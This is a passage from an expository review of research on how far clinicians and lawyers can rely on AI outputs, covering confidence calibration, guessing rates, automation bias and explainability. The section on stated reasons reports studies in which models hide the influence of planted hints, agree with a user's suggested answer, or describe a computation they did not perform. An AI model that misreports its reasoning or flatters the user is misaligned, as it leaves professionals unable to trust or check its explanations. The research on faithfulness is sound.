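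The confidence percentage a model states is the easiest signal for a user to get, but in older models it was nearly useless. In Bentegeac and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 typically stated 100 percent confidence but answered only about 60 percent of the questions correctly. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, which tested four models on China's nursing exam, found that 88 to 94 percent of wrong answers came with high stated confidence. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a correlation of at most 0.124 between stated certainty and accuracy.

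Some newer models state their confidence more accurately. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties. They grouped the answers by stated confidence, measured the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 6.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3 for GPT-5, 9.4 for Gemini 2.5 and 12.7 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 answered more questions correctly than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was overconfident. The average gap also varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for skin conditions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, so a clinician who has learned to trust the stated confidence in one specialty could be misled in another.

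As with sepsis scores, good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores help separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 could have achieved good calibration by giving every answer a confidence of 91 percent, its overall accuracy.

Agreement between repeated answers has a different weakness. Ren and colleagues point out that it shows how strongly a model favors an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. A fever alone could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model that has seen far more text about flu may answer "flu" every time. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Diabetica-7B, a small medical model, often gave the same wrong answer across ten runs.

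Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of measuring confidence on open-ended diagnosis, and no type of signal was best on all three datasets. Stated confidence was best at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones on two of them. On the third, which used licensing exam cases, it did poorly, and agreement among answers did best. They also revealed each case in six stages, from a single sentence to the full record. GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose almost exactly with its accuracy (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99), while a simple count of matching answers followed accuracy much less closely on two datasets. Each correlation rests on only six points, so it shows that the averages rise together but is little help in judging the confidence stated for a single patient.

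Training can improve these signals. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a signal that takes the most common of several answers and averages the confidence stated with it. Extra training cut its calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar types of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. The questions were not specifically medical, and 18 points is still a large error. But *Position* (2026) cites evidence that another kind of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, can make calibration worse.

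### How often models guess

A model could also avoid errors by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including health and law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the "hallucination rate" as

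wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

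A model with a high guessing rate may still give few wrong answers, because the rate leaves out the questions the model gets right. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the net score and either the accuracy or the guessing rate, readers can work out roughly how many of 100 questions a model gets right, gets wrong or leaves unanswered.

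| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | Over 50% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

The last column matters most to someone reading an answer. Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Carbon, but an answer from Carbon is less likely to be wrong. A lawyer who checks every claim might prefer Fable, while a nurse who has no time to check might be safer with Carbon or Argon. The questions are deliberately hard, so error rates would probably be lower for everyday professional questions.

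The scoring rule also affects which behavior looks best. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses nothing, guessing can only raise the score. Under the net score, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so guessing raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, which is too low a threshold for a drug dose.

### Stated reasons and the actual computation

Early medical tests showed that a correct answer can come with faulty reasoning. Barot describes a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues in which a model had to describe a medical image, recall relevant knowledge, reason through the case and choose a diagnosis from a list. Its diagnoses were highly accurate and sometimes better than physicians', but it often misread the image and justified a correct diagnosis with faulty reasoning. Barot worries that a doctor who couldn't see the image might believe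 the false description, and that a doctor who noticed the faulty reasoning might reject a correct diagnosis.

A model's reasons can also be sound without describing what it did. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation misdescribes the computation but is a good argument that the answer is 95. Jin and colleagues' model gave a bad argument for a right answer, which is worse for a doctor who relies on the argument.

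Many later models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text reveals what influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) does it as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say B.
2. Pick another option at random, say D, and ask again with the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D" in front.
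3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to D, since the hint probably caused the change.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Results depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a model acknowledged a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of cases according to one automatic judge and 82.6 percent according to another method. The results differed most for hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with the user. The reasoning text also acknowledged hints more often than the final answer did, so a user who sees only the answer would miss some of these influences. The researchers measured that gap with a keyword search and treat its size as approximate.

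Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is not always misleading. Answers vary from run to run, so some would have changed to D anyway. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that such reasoning can still be faithful, for example if the written steps did lead to the answer and the hint only made one of them more likely. *Thought Branches* (2025) investigates this by restarting the reasoning at different points and comparing the resulting answers. It raises the possibility that a hint creates a subtle bias that builds up over many sentences, so that no single sentence would look wrong.

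Doctors and lawyers may unintentionally tell a model which answer they expect, as when a doctor writes, "I suspect pneumonia, what do you think?" If the model agrees, she can't tell from its explanation whether the symptoms or her suggestion led to that answer.

### Which checks test the answer

Still, text has an advantage over a score alone because it contains claims that a user can check. If a language model warns that a patient's low potassium makes digoxin dangerous, a clinician can look up the laboratory result and the guideline, just as she can with a programmed warning. She can also ask the model for a source or for the strongest argument against its conclusion. These checks test the argument itself, so they work whether or not the text describes the model's computation.

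But many of the questions a user can ask only produce more plausible text.

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Ask for reasons or a percentage | Plausibility; a stated percentage is informative only if someone has tested its calibration |
| Ask "are you sure?" | Whether the answer survives a challenge |
| Ask again, or ask another model | Stability; an error common to all the answers goes unnoticed |
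| Change one fact and ask again | Whether the answer depends on that fact, but not whether it should |
| Ask for a source without opening it | Plausibility |
| Open the source and read it | Whether it exists and supports the claim |
| Compare the text with the record or image | The facts on which the answer is based |
| Order a test or follow the outcome | The answer itself |

*Certainty robustness* (2026), which studies how models respond when a user challenges them, cites research on why a model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. High token probabilities reflect what sounds plausible given the training data, rather than verified facts. When challenged, a model may repeat an error or abandon a correct answer.

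Asking a second model is also a weaker check than it seems. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, pairs of models agreed with each other on 70 to 79 percent of answers, but each model agreed with the court on only 46 to 54 percent, so their agreement was a poor guide to how the court had ruled. The models may have agreed so often because they share training texts or because the short summaries favored one side.

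Software can do part of the checking. Ren and colleagues built MedConf, which retrieves 15 passages about a proposed diagnosis from medical literature, textbooks and Wikipedia. It then lists the expected symptoms and marks whether the patient's account supports, contradicts or omits each one. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. Fever fits, but other decisive symptoms are missing, so the confidence is only 30 out of 100. A language model still does the matching and sets the number, so both can be wrong. The list is probably more useful than the number, because a doctor can check each item and ask the patient about the missing ones.

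Checking a system's answer sometimes requires the expertise the user hoped to get from it. *Caveat Lector* (2024) makes this point about legal questions that have several defensible answers. A user who gets two such answers must judge which is viable, and may need a lawyer to do so.

Checking every claim in a text also won't reveal what the text leaves out. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* describes an answer that omitted new blood clots in a patient's veins. Every sentence in such an answer could be true, and the reader would find the omission only by reading the original report.

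## How professionals read and use the outputs

A clinician using a score, an explanation or a page of advice has to work out what it means, combine it with what she already knows about the patient, and decide whether to follow it. Researchers have run experiments on each step, mostly with doctors. Large mistakes are common at every step, and they don't all go in the same direction.

### Reading the number

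Many clinicians have trouble with probabilities even when no AI is involved. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in US primary care. The survey described common cases and asked how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table compares the median answers with the ranges that published research supports.

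| Disease | Before the test: research / answer | After a positive result: research / answer | After a negative result: research / answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% / 80% | 46–65% / 95% | 10–19% / 50% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% / 5% | 3–9% / 50% | under 0.05% / 5% |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart | 1–4.4% / 10% | 2–11% / 70% | 0.43–2.5% / 5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% / 20% | 0–8.3% / 80% | 0–0.11% / 5% |

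Much of the error came from estimates of the risk before the test. A positive mammogram multiplies the odds of breast cancer by 13 to 33. If the risk before the test is 0.25 percent, a factor of 20 raises it to about 5 percent. A doctor who instead starts from 5 percent and correctly applies the same factor gets 51 percent, which is almost exactly the median answer but about ten times too high. For the heart test, the answers also overstated how much a positive result changes the odds. It should multiply them by 2 to 2.7, but the typical answers implied a factor of 21.

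One question asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, and gave all the numbers needed to work it out. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 1 sick person and about 50 healthy ones test positive, so the chance of disease after a positive result is about 2 percent. The median answer was 95 percent. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same answer from 414 doctors in Istanbul, who also overestimated the risk in all six clinical cases they were given.

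These questions were about ordinary tests, but they matter for AI because a clinician judges a score partly by comparing it with her own estimate. If she believes that a patient has an 80 percent chance of pneumonia and a well-calibrated model says 35 percent, the model will look badly wrong. (More than half of the people in the US survey were still in residency training, but fully trained doctors gave similar answers.)

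Clinicians also interpret scores using measurements they know. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), HIV clinicians interpreted AI risk predictions mainly by looking at the patient's viral load and CD4 count, two standard blood tests. This check is reasonable, but it works best when the score agrees with the tests, and in those cases the score adds the least information.

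### Words such as "high risk"

Probabilities can still be misread when they are replaced with words. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with radiologists that used a probability scale with labels common in radiology reports. The scale labelled 10 to 30 percent "very unlikely" and 30 to 50 percent "unlikely". A patient with a 12 percent risk of sepsis would therefore be "very unlikely" to have it, but a hospital with a 10 percent treatment threshold should treat her. If her doctor took "very unlikely" to mean "no need to act", she would wrongly go untreated.

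"High risk" can also mean either that an outcome is likely or only that a person scored higher than most others. Brown and colleagues told the nurses and physicians in their survey that the model had identified each patient as at high risk of deterioration, which meant that the score was in the top 5 percent. If 2 percent of all patients deteriorate and every one of them scores in the top 5 percent, the average risk in that group is still only 2/5, or 40 percent. The same ambiguity arises when a judge reads that a defendant is at high risk of reoffending.

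### Combining the score with other evidence

In one of the most detailed studies of the second step, Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The model, CheXpert, is a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it had no access to the history. Most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

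The model had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its answers. A statistical formula that combined the model's probability with the radiologist's own reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the model's lacked.

Showing radiologists the model's probabilities did not make them more accurate on average. They did take the model into account, since the gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18 percent. The model helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, but made them less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. By contrast, the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent.

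Extra information should never make decisions worse on average for someone who handles evidence correctly. Agarwal and colleagues found two errors that together explain the pattern. The radiologists gave the model's output too little weight and treated it as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The second error is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The radiologist looks for a shadow on each patient's X-ray, and the software flags some of the patients based on the same X-rays.

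| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, flagged | 144 | 96 |
| Shadow, not flagged | 16 | 64 |
| No shadow, flagged | 16 | 64 |
| No shadow, not flagged | 24 | 576 |

A shadow appears in 160 patients with pneumonia and 160 without, so a radiologist who sees a shadow should estimate the risk of pneumonia at 50 percent. The software flags 80 percent of the patients with pneumonia and 20 percent of the others, so a flag taken alone multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four. If the radiologist applies this factor to her own estimate, even odds become 4 to 1, or a risk of 80 percent.

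The first row of the table shows that 144 of the 240 patients with both a shadow and a flag have pneumonia, so the correct figure is 60 percent. The flag adds only a little because the software raised it in large part because of the shadow. A radiologist who arrives at 80 percent has counted the shadow twice, once when she saw it herself and again through the software's flag.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists actually combined the two sources. In their best-fitting model,

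final odds = (factor from the AI)^0.26 × (own odds)^0.88.

Someone who gave both sources full weight would have an exponent of 1 for each. In the pneumonia example, the radiologist's own odds are 1 and the factor from the AI is 4, so her final odds are 4^0.26, or about 1.43. That is a risk of 59 percent, close to the correct 60 percent. Her two errors happen to cancel here, because she counts the shadow twice but gives the second count little weight.

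Treating the model as an independent opinion and giving it little weight are errors that don't cancel when the model's output should lower the radiologist's estimate. Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients, and for one patient the radiologist estimates 50 percent and the model gives 30 percent. Taken alone, 30 percent is evidence for the condition because it is well above 10. But if the model usually gives about 50 percent to X-rays with a shadow like this patient's, then 30 percent suggests that this shadow looks less worrying than most, and she should lower her estimate. If she treats the model as an independent opinion, she will raise her estimate instead, and giving the model little weight only makes the mistake smaller. In the experiment, when the model's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning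 would have lowered them.

Double counting may also make people too confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their classification in 9.7 percent of readings but their confidence in 19.2 percent, and confidence rose much more often than it fell. The study had no group that reassessed the images without AI, so some of the rise may come from looking a second time. But if the AI agreed with a resident because it had detected the same spot on the same image, its agreement was weaker evidence than the resident might think.

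The results held up under several other definitions of the correct answer, which matters because the five specialists could agree and still be wrong, and could share mistakes with the other radiologists. The effect of AI varied among radiologists, and 48 percent of them improved with it. Experience did not reliably predict who would benefit, but Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which people who judged their own ability more accurately gained more. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

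### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The opposite is **under-reliance**, or ignoring good advice. In a 1999 marketing experiment by Goodwin and Fildes, for example, participants mostly ignored reliable forecasts.

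Barot argues that both biases arise because people who cannot evaluate an output fall back on a general habit of trust or doubt. If she is right, telling professionals to be more skeptical would mostly replace one bias with the other.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a striking demonstration of automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell sharply:

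- from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced radiologists
- from 81.3 to 24.8 percent for moderately experienced ones
- from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced ones.

Even the most experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. But the experiment used made-up suggestions, and radiologists might behave differently with a product they had used for months.

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice such errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In six of the cases they also saw an AI model's predictions,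 three from a normal model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map as an explanation, displayed as a heatmap over the X-ray.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density.

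| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The heatmaps reduced the accuracy lost to the biased model by 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plausible range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible, but the experiment shows that heatmaps fall far short of solving the problem. Jabbour thinks the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A doctor who sees a highlighted collarbone has to realize that the model is responding to age and that age is a bad reason for this diagnosis.

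Other experiments have also found little benefit from such maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent unaided, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Pointing to a location may even make bad advice more convincing. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. The researchers concluded that physicians may rely on the AI too much when it points to a specific area of the image.

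### Advice from language models

Early experiments with language models found that professionals relied on them too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it. Physicians with access to the model therefore missed most of its potential benefit. They may have rejected its good advice or may not have asked the questions that would have produced it.

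Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues studied how the model presents its advice in a larger experiment from April 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 |
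|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw a ranked list, but about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They also agreed with the diagnosis about as often whether or not the explanation was correct.

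Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison left out the cases where a better answer could have helped most. The figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format, and some radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without it.

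The result for the ranked list is the most surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. A list already ranked by GPT-4 may have made them feel that this work was done.

Outside experiments, the influence of a language model can be hard to detect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested a chatbot with real patients. The researchers trained software to identify doctors' notes from chatbot-assisted consultations, but it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans between consultations with and without the chatbot. This is evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but the results could have been the same whether doctors carefully checked every suggestion or ignored the chatbot.

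### Overrides in everyday work

Few studies follow professionals over years of ordinary use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12 percent by the second year. When the AI found no clot, they agreed 97 percent of the time.

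Whether this is good news depends on how many of the flags are false. If 12 percent are, the radiologists may have learned to trust the software the right amount. If 25 percent are, they now accept many errors that they used to catch. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is a crude measure that could miss a moderate number of wrong diagnoses. Each radiologist also read nearly twice as many scans per month, so some may have had less time to question the software.

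Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others using the same software accepted nearly all of them, so Barot's explanation can't be complete. The reader's habits matter as well as how hard an output is to evaluate.

Overrides are even harder to evaluate in criminal courts. If a judge ignores a low risk score and keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have committed a crime if released. Researchers see outcomes only for defendants whom judges release. Agarwal and colleagues call this the **selective labels problem** and cite it as a central difficulty in studies of bail decisions. Judges don't see the missing outcomes either, so they can't learn from mistakenly detaining someone.

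### What professionals ask for

Clinicians seem less interested in how a model works than in what to do with its output. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know a system's limits, which patients it suits, and how much weight to give it compared with their own judgment. The AI experts tended to focus on performance measures and technical settings. One clinician thought doctors would always need AI specialists and added, "You won't have to understand everything either."

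One of the experts doubted that performance measures mean much to doctors. He said they know that a higher AUC is better and that 0.5 is no better than chance, but most probably assume that the figure applies equally to all patients. A doctor who assumes this would miss a weakness like that of the collapsed-lung network, whose AUC was much lower for the untreated patients who most needed it.

Several clinicians had learned how a system behaves by changing the inputs and watching the output. One described entering an age of 70 for a patient who was 80 but unusually fit. This can add information that the model lacks, but if the record already includes other signs of fitness, such as good kidney function or few medications, lowering the age counts the same fact twice.

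Sixteen interviews can't show how common these views are, and only 8 of the 26 invited clinicians took part. Some participants found the available information too technical, while others wanted more of it.

In Brown and colleagues' July 2026 survey of which explanations clinicians prefer, 39 nurses and physicians rated attributions, counterfactuals and if-then rules. On a scale from −2 to +2, they agreed most strongly that attributions had increased their trust in the model (0.54, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules). Attributions also scored highest for understanding. About three quarters preferred a short list of the top features to a full one, and 18 of the 39 wanted to see more than one type of explanation.

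However, the model and an expert clinician both rated all five patients in the survey as high-risk. Trusting the model more was right in every case, so the survey couldn't detect the kind of misplaced trust that Jabbour and colleagues found.

The wish for practical guidance also appears in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), which observed clinicians thinking aloud while using AI information. Some resisted the idea of using it. Others used it to interpret measurements, assess the patient's overall condition and check a treatment plan they were considering. The information was useful to them both before and after they had made up their minds.

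### Showing how sure the system is

The clinicians interviewed in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) liked graphs that showed the spread of a prediction. But they thought the system would also need to display notices, based on its own uncertainty, about when to rely on it and when not to.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies and found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Signals of the AI's confidence, relevant explanations and feedback on performance were among the factors that influenced this match. Three of the 11 studies also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

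But in the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists saw the model's probabilities and still did worse when its predictions were uncertain. A probability of 40 percent was meant to show that the prediction was inconclusive, but many of them seem to have taken it as a reason to raise their own estimate. A notice that says "the model is unsure about this patient, rely on your own reading" might work better because it requires no calculation.

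*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is designed to give 50 physicians a color-coded confidence signal for each case and information about the language model's general accuracy. It was recruiting in March 2026. The usefulness of this approach will depend on how accurate the signals are, since a green signal on a wrong answer could make automation bias worse.

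### Learning where a system errs

Training can address the problem more directly by showing people examples of a system's successes and failures. Barot describes a method that Mozannar and colleagues tested in 2022 on a task in which people answer questions about a text with help from an AI model. It works as follows:

1. The developers select typical cases of several kinds: some where the model is confident and right, some where it is confident and wrong, and some where it is unsure.
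2. The user works through these cases and gets feedback on each one.
3. She forms a picture of when the model tends to fail, including when its stated confidence is misleading.
4. In new cases, she decides whether to leave the answer to the model or work it out herself.

People who had this training made better decisions about when to hand a question to the model. But the task was much simpler than medical diagnosis, and anyone could check an answer by rereading the text. A radiologist often can't find out whether the AI was right until much later, if ever.

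The choice of examples seems to matter a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues also prepared their participants, with written instructions, a video, test questions and 50 example X-rays with the AI's output. The radiologists still combined the evidence badly, so getting used to a system's outputs is not enough. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the AI's suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms, which in effect trained participants to trust it too much. A system that is wrong in one case out of ten still has a 35 percent chance of getting ten in a row right (0.9^10), so a clinician who tries new software on a handful of patients can easily become overconfident in it.

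Training clinicians may matter for language models as well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that recent work suggests physicians benefit more from AI when they are also trained to use it. A hospital could base such training on cases from its own records in which its model was wrong with high confidence. For the sepsis software, these might include stable patients whose medication lists resemble those of people with sepsis. A clinician who had seen several such cases would have a specific reason to check the Bed 4 patient's medication list before acting on the 73 percent. She would need new examples whenever the hospital retrained the model, because the new version could fail on different patients.

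## Whether a reliable system must also be understood

A clinician who checks the medication list before acting on a sepsis score is using what she knows about how the model fails. If testing had shown that the score was reliable, she might not need that knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether she would. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

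### The case for understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch assume that a black-box system is more accurate than any doctor and draws on more evidence. Other things being equal, a doctor then has a duty to follow it, just as a general practitioner should accept an expert's reading of a scan. But they think this duty conflicts with the duty to help patients make informed decisions.

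In their example, a network estimates that a patient called Mary has a 92 percent risk of an aggressive breast cancer. It uses hundreds of variables, and no one can explain why they correlate with cancer. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, the doctor can say little more than that the system is usually right. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts far above the hormone treatment that Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but can't explain why the hormone treatment ranks so low.

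The first version is weaker. If the network is well calibrated, the doctor can tell Mary that about 92 of 100 women with this result develop the cancer, which is as much as she would get from many risk calculators. Even if the doctor could interpret the network, Mary might not learn how to lower her risk, because the features it uses need not be causes of the cancer.

In the second version, the reason could change Mary's decision. Suppose doctors had mostly given the hormone treatment to women who were too frail for surgery. Those women would have done worse on any treatment, so the network would rank this one low for a reason that doesn't apply to Mary if she is otherwise healthy. This is the same kind of error as the asthma rule. But a randomized trial of the two treatments would also reveal it, without anyone interpreting the network.

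Mangalam and Kiyono are more concerned with detecting failures, and worry about methods that "work until they fail" in ways no one can diagnose. They distinguish *interpretability* (whether people can read a method's reasoning) from *mechanistic validity* (whether the method reflects real biology) and *interrogability* (whether people can test its behavior, for instance by changing the inputs).

Their example of a readable method of doubtful validity is the correction of the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat on an ECG that gets shorter as the heart beats faster. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root. At 100 beats per minute, beats are 0.6 seconds apart, and a measured interval of 360 milliseconds becomes 465 with Bazett's formula and 427 with Fridericia's. If the limit is 450, only the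 Bazett result counts as prolonged, so the choice of formula might determine whether a doctor withholds a drug.

Clinicians may not know which formula their ECG machine uses, although any medical student could follow both. Mangalam and Kiyono take this as a sign that people have stopped expecting to understand their methods. The example also shows a limit of their position, because Bazett's formula overcorrects the QT interval at high heart rates, and nobody could discover that from the formula alone, without measurements from real hearts.

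### Drugs, instruments and computational reliabilism

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on things it can't explain. Doctors prescribe acetaminophen and metformin without fully knowing how the drugs work. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) adds that citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why. London holds that rigorous tests are often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain their results. On his view, a doctor who prefers a less accurate tool because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk.

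Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend black boxes in medicine with a theory called **computational reliabilism**. According to Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. People establish this through three types of "reliability indicators": the algorithm's technical performance, sound scientific practice in building and using it, and scrutiny by a community of experts. Durán compares this to the way scientists trust a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report.

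Durán does not think accuracy is enough. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal", with an AUC of 0.95. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the network had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still denies that the network's classification could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal.

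He seems right about the photos, but his example brings the two positions closer together. Someone who rejects this network despite its accuracy relies on a judgment about what a face could have to do with crime, which is a kind of understanding of the subject rather than of the network.

For risk scores, the definition also has to replace truth with calibration, since a score of 73 percent is neither true nor false for one patient. Because sepsis is rare, a program that always answers "no sepsis" would count as reliable unless the other indicators ruled it out.

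Critics also doubt that drugs and instruments are good comparisons. Bjerring and Busch point out that a doctor may not know how a blood test works, but some expert does and could explain it. Even if no one knows how a drug works, the doctor knows who took part in the trials and how they fared. This is a good argument against using an untested model, but a much weaker one against using a model that has been through a large trial, because the doctor then has the same kind of information about the model as about the drug.

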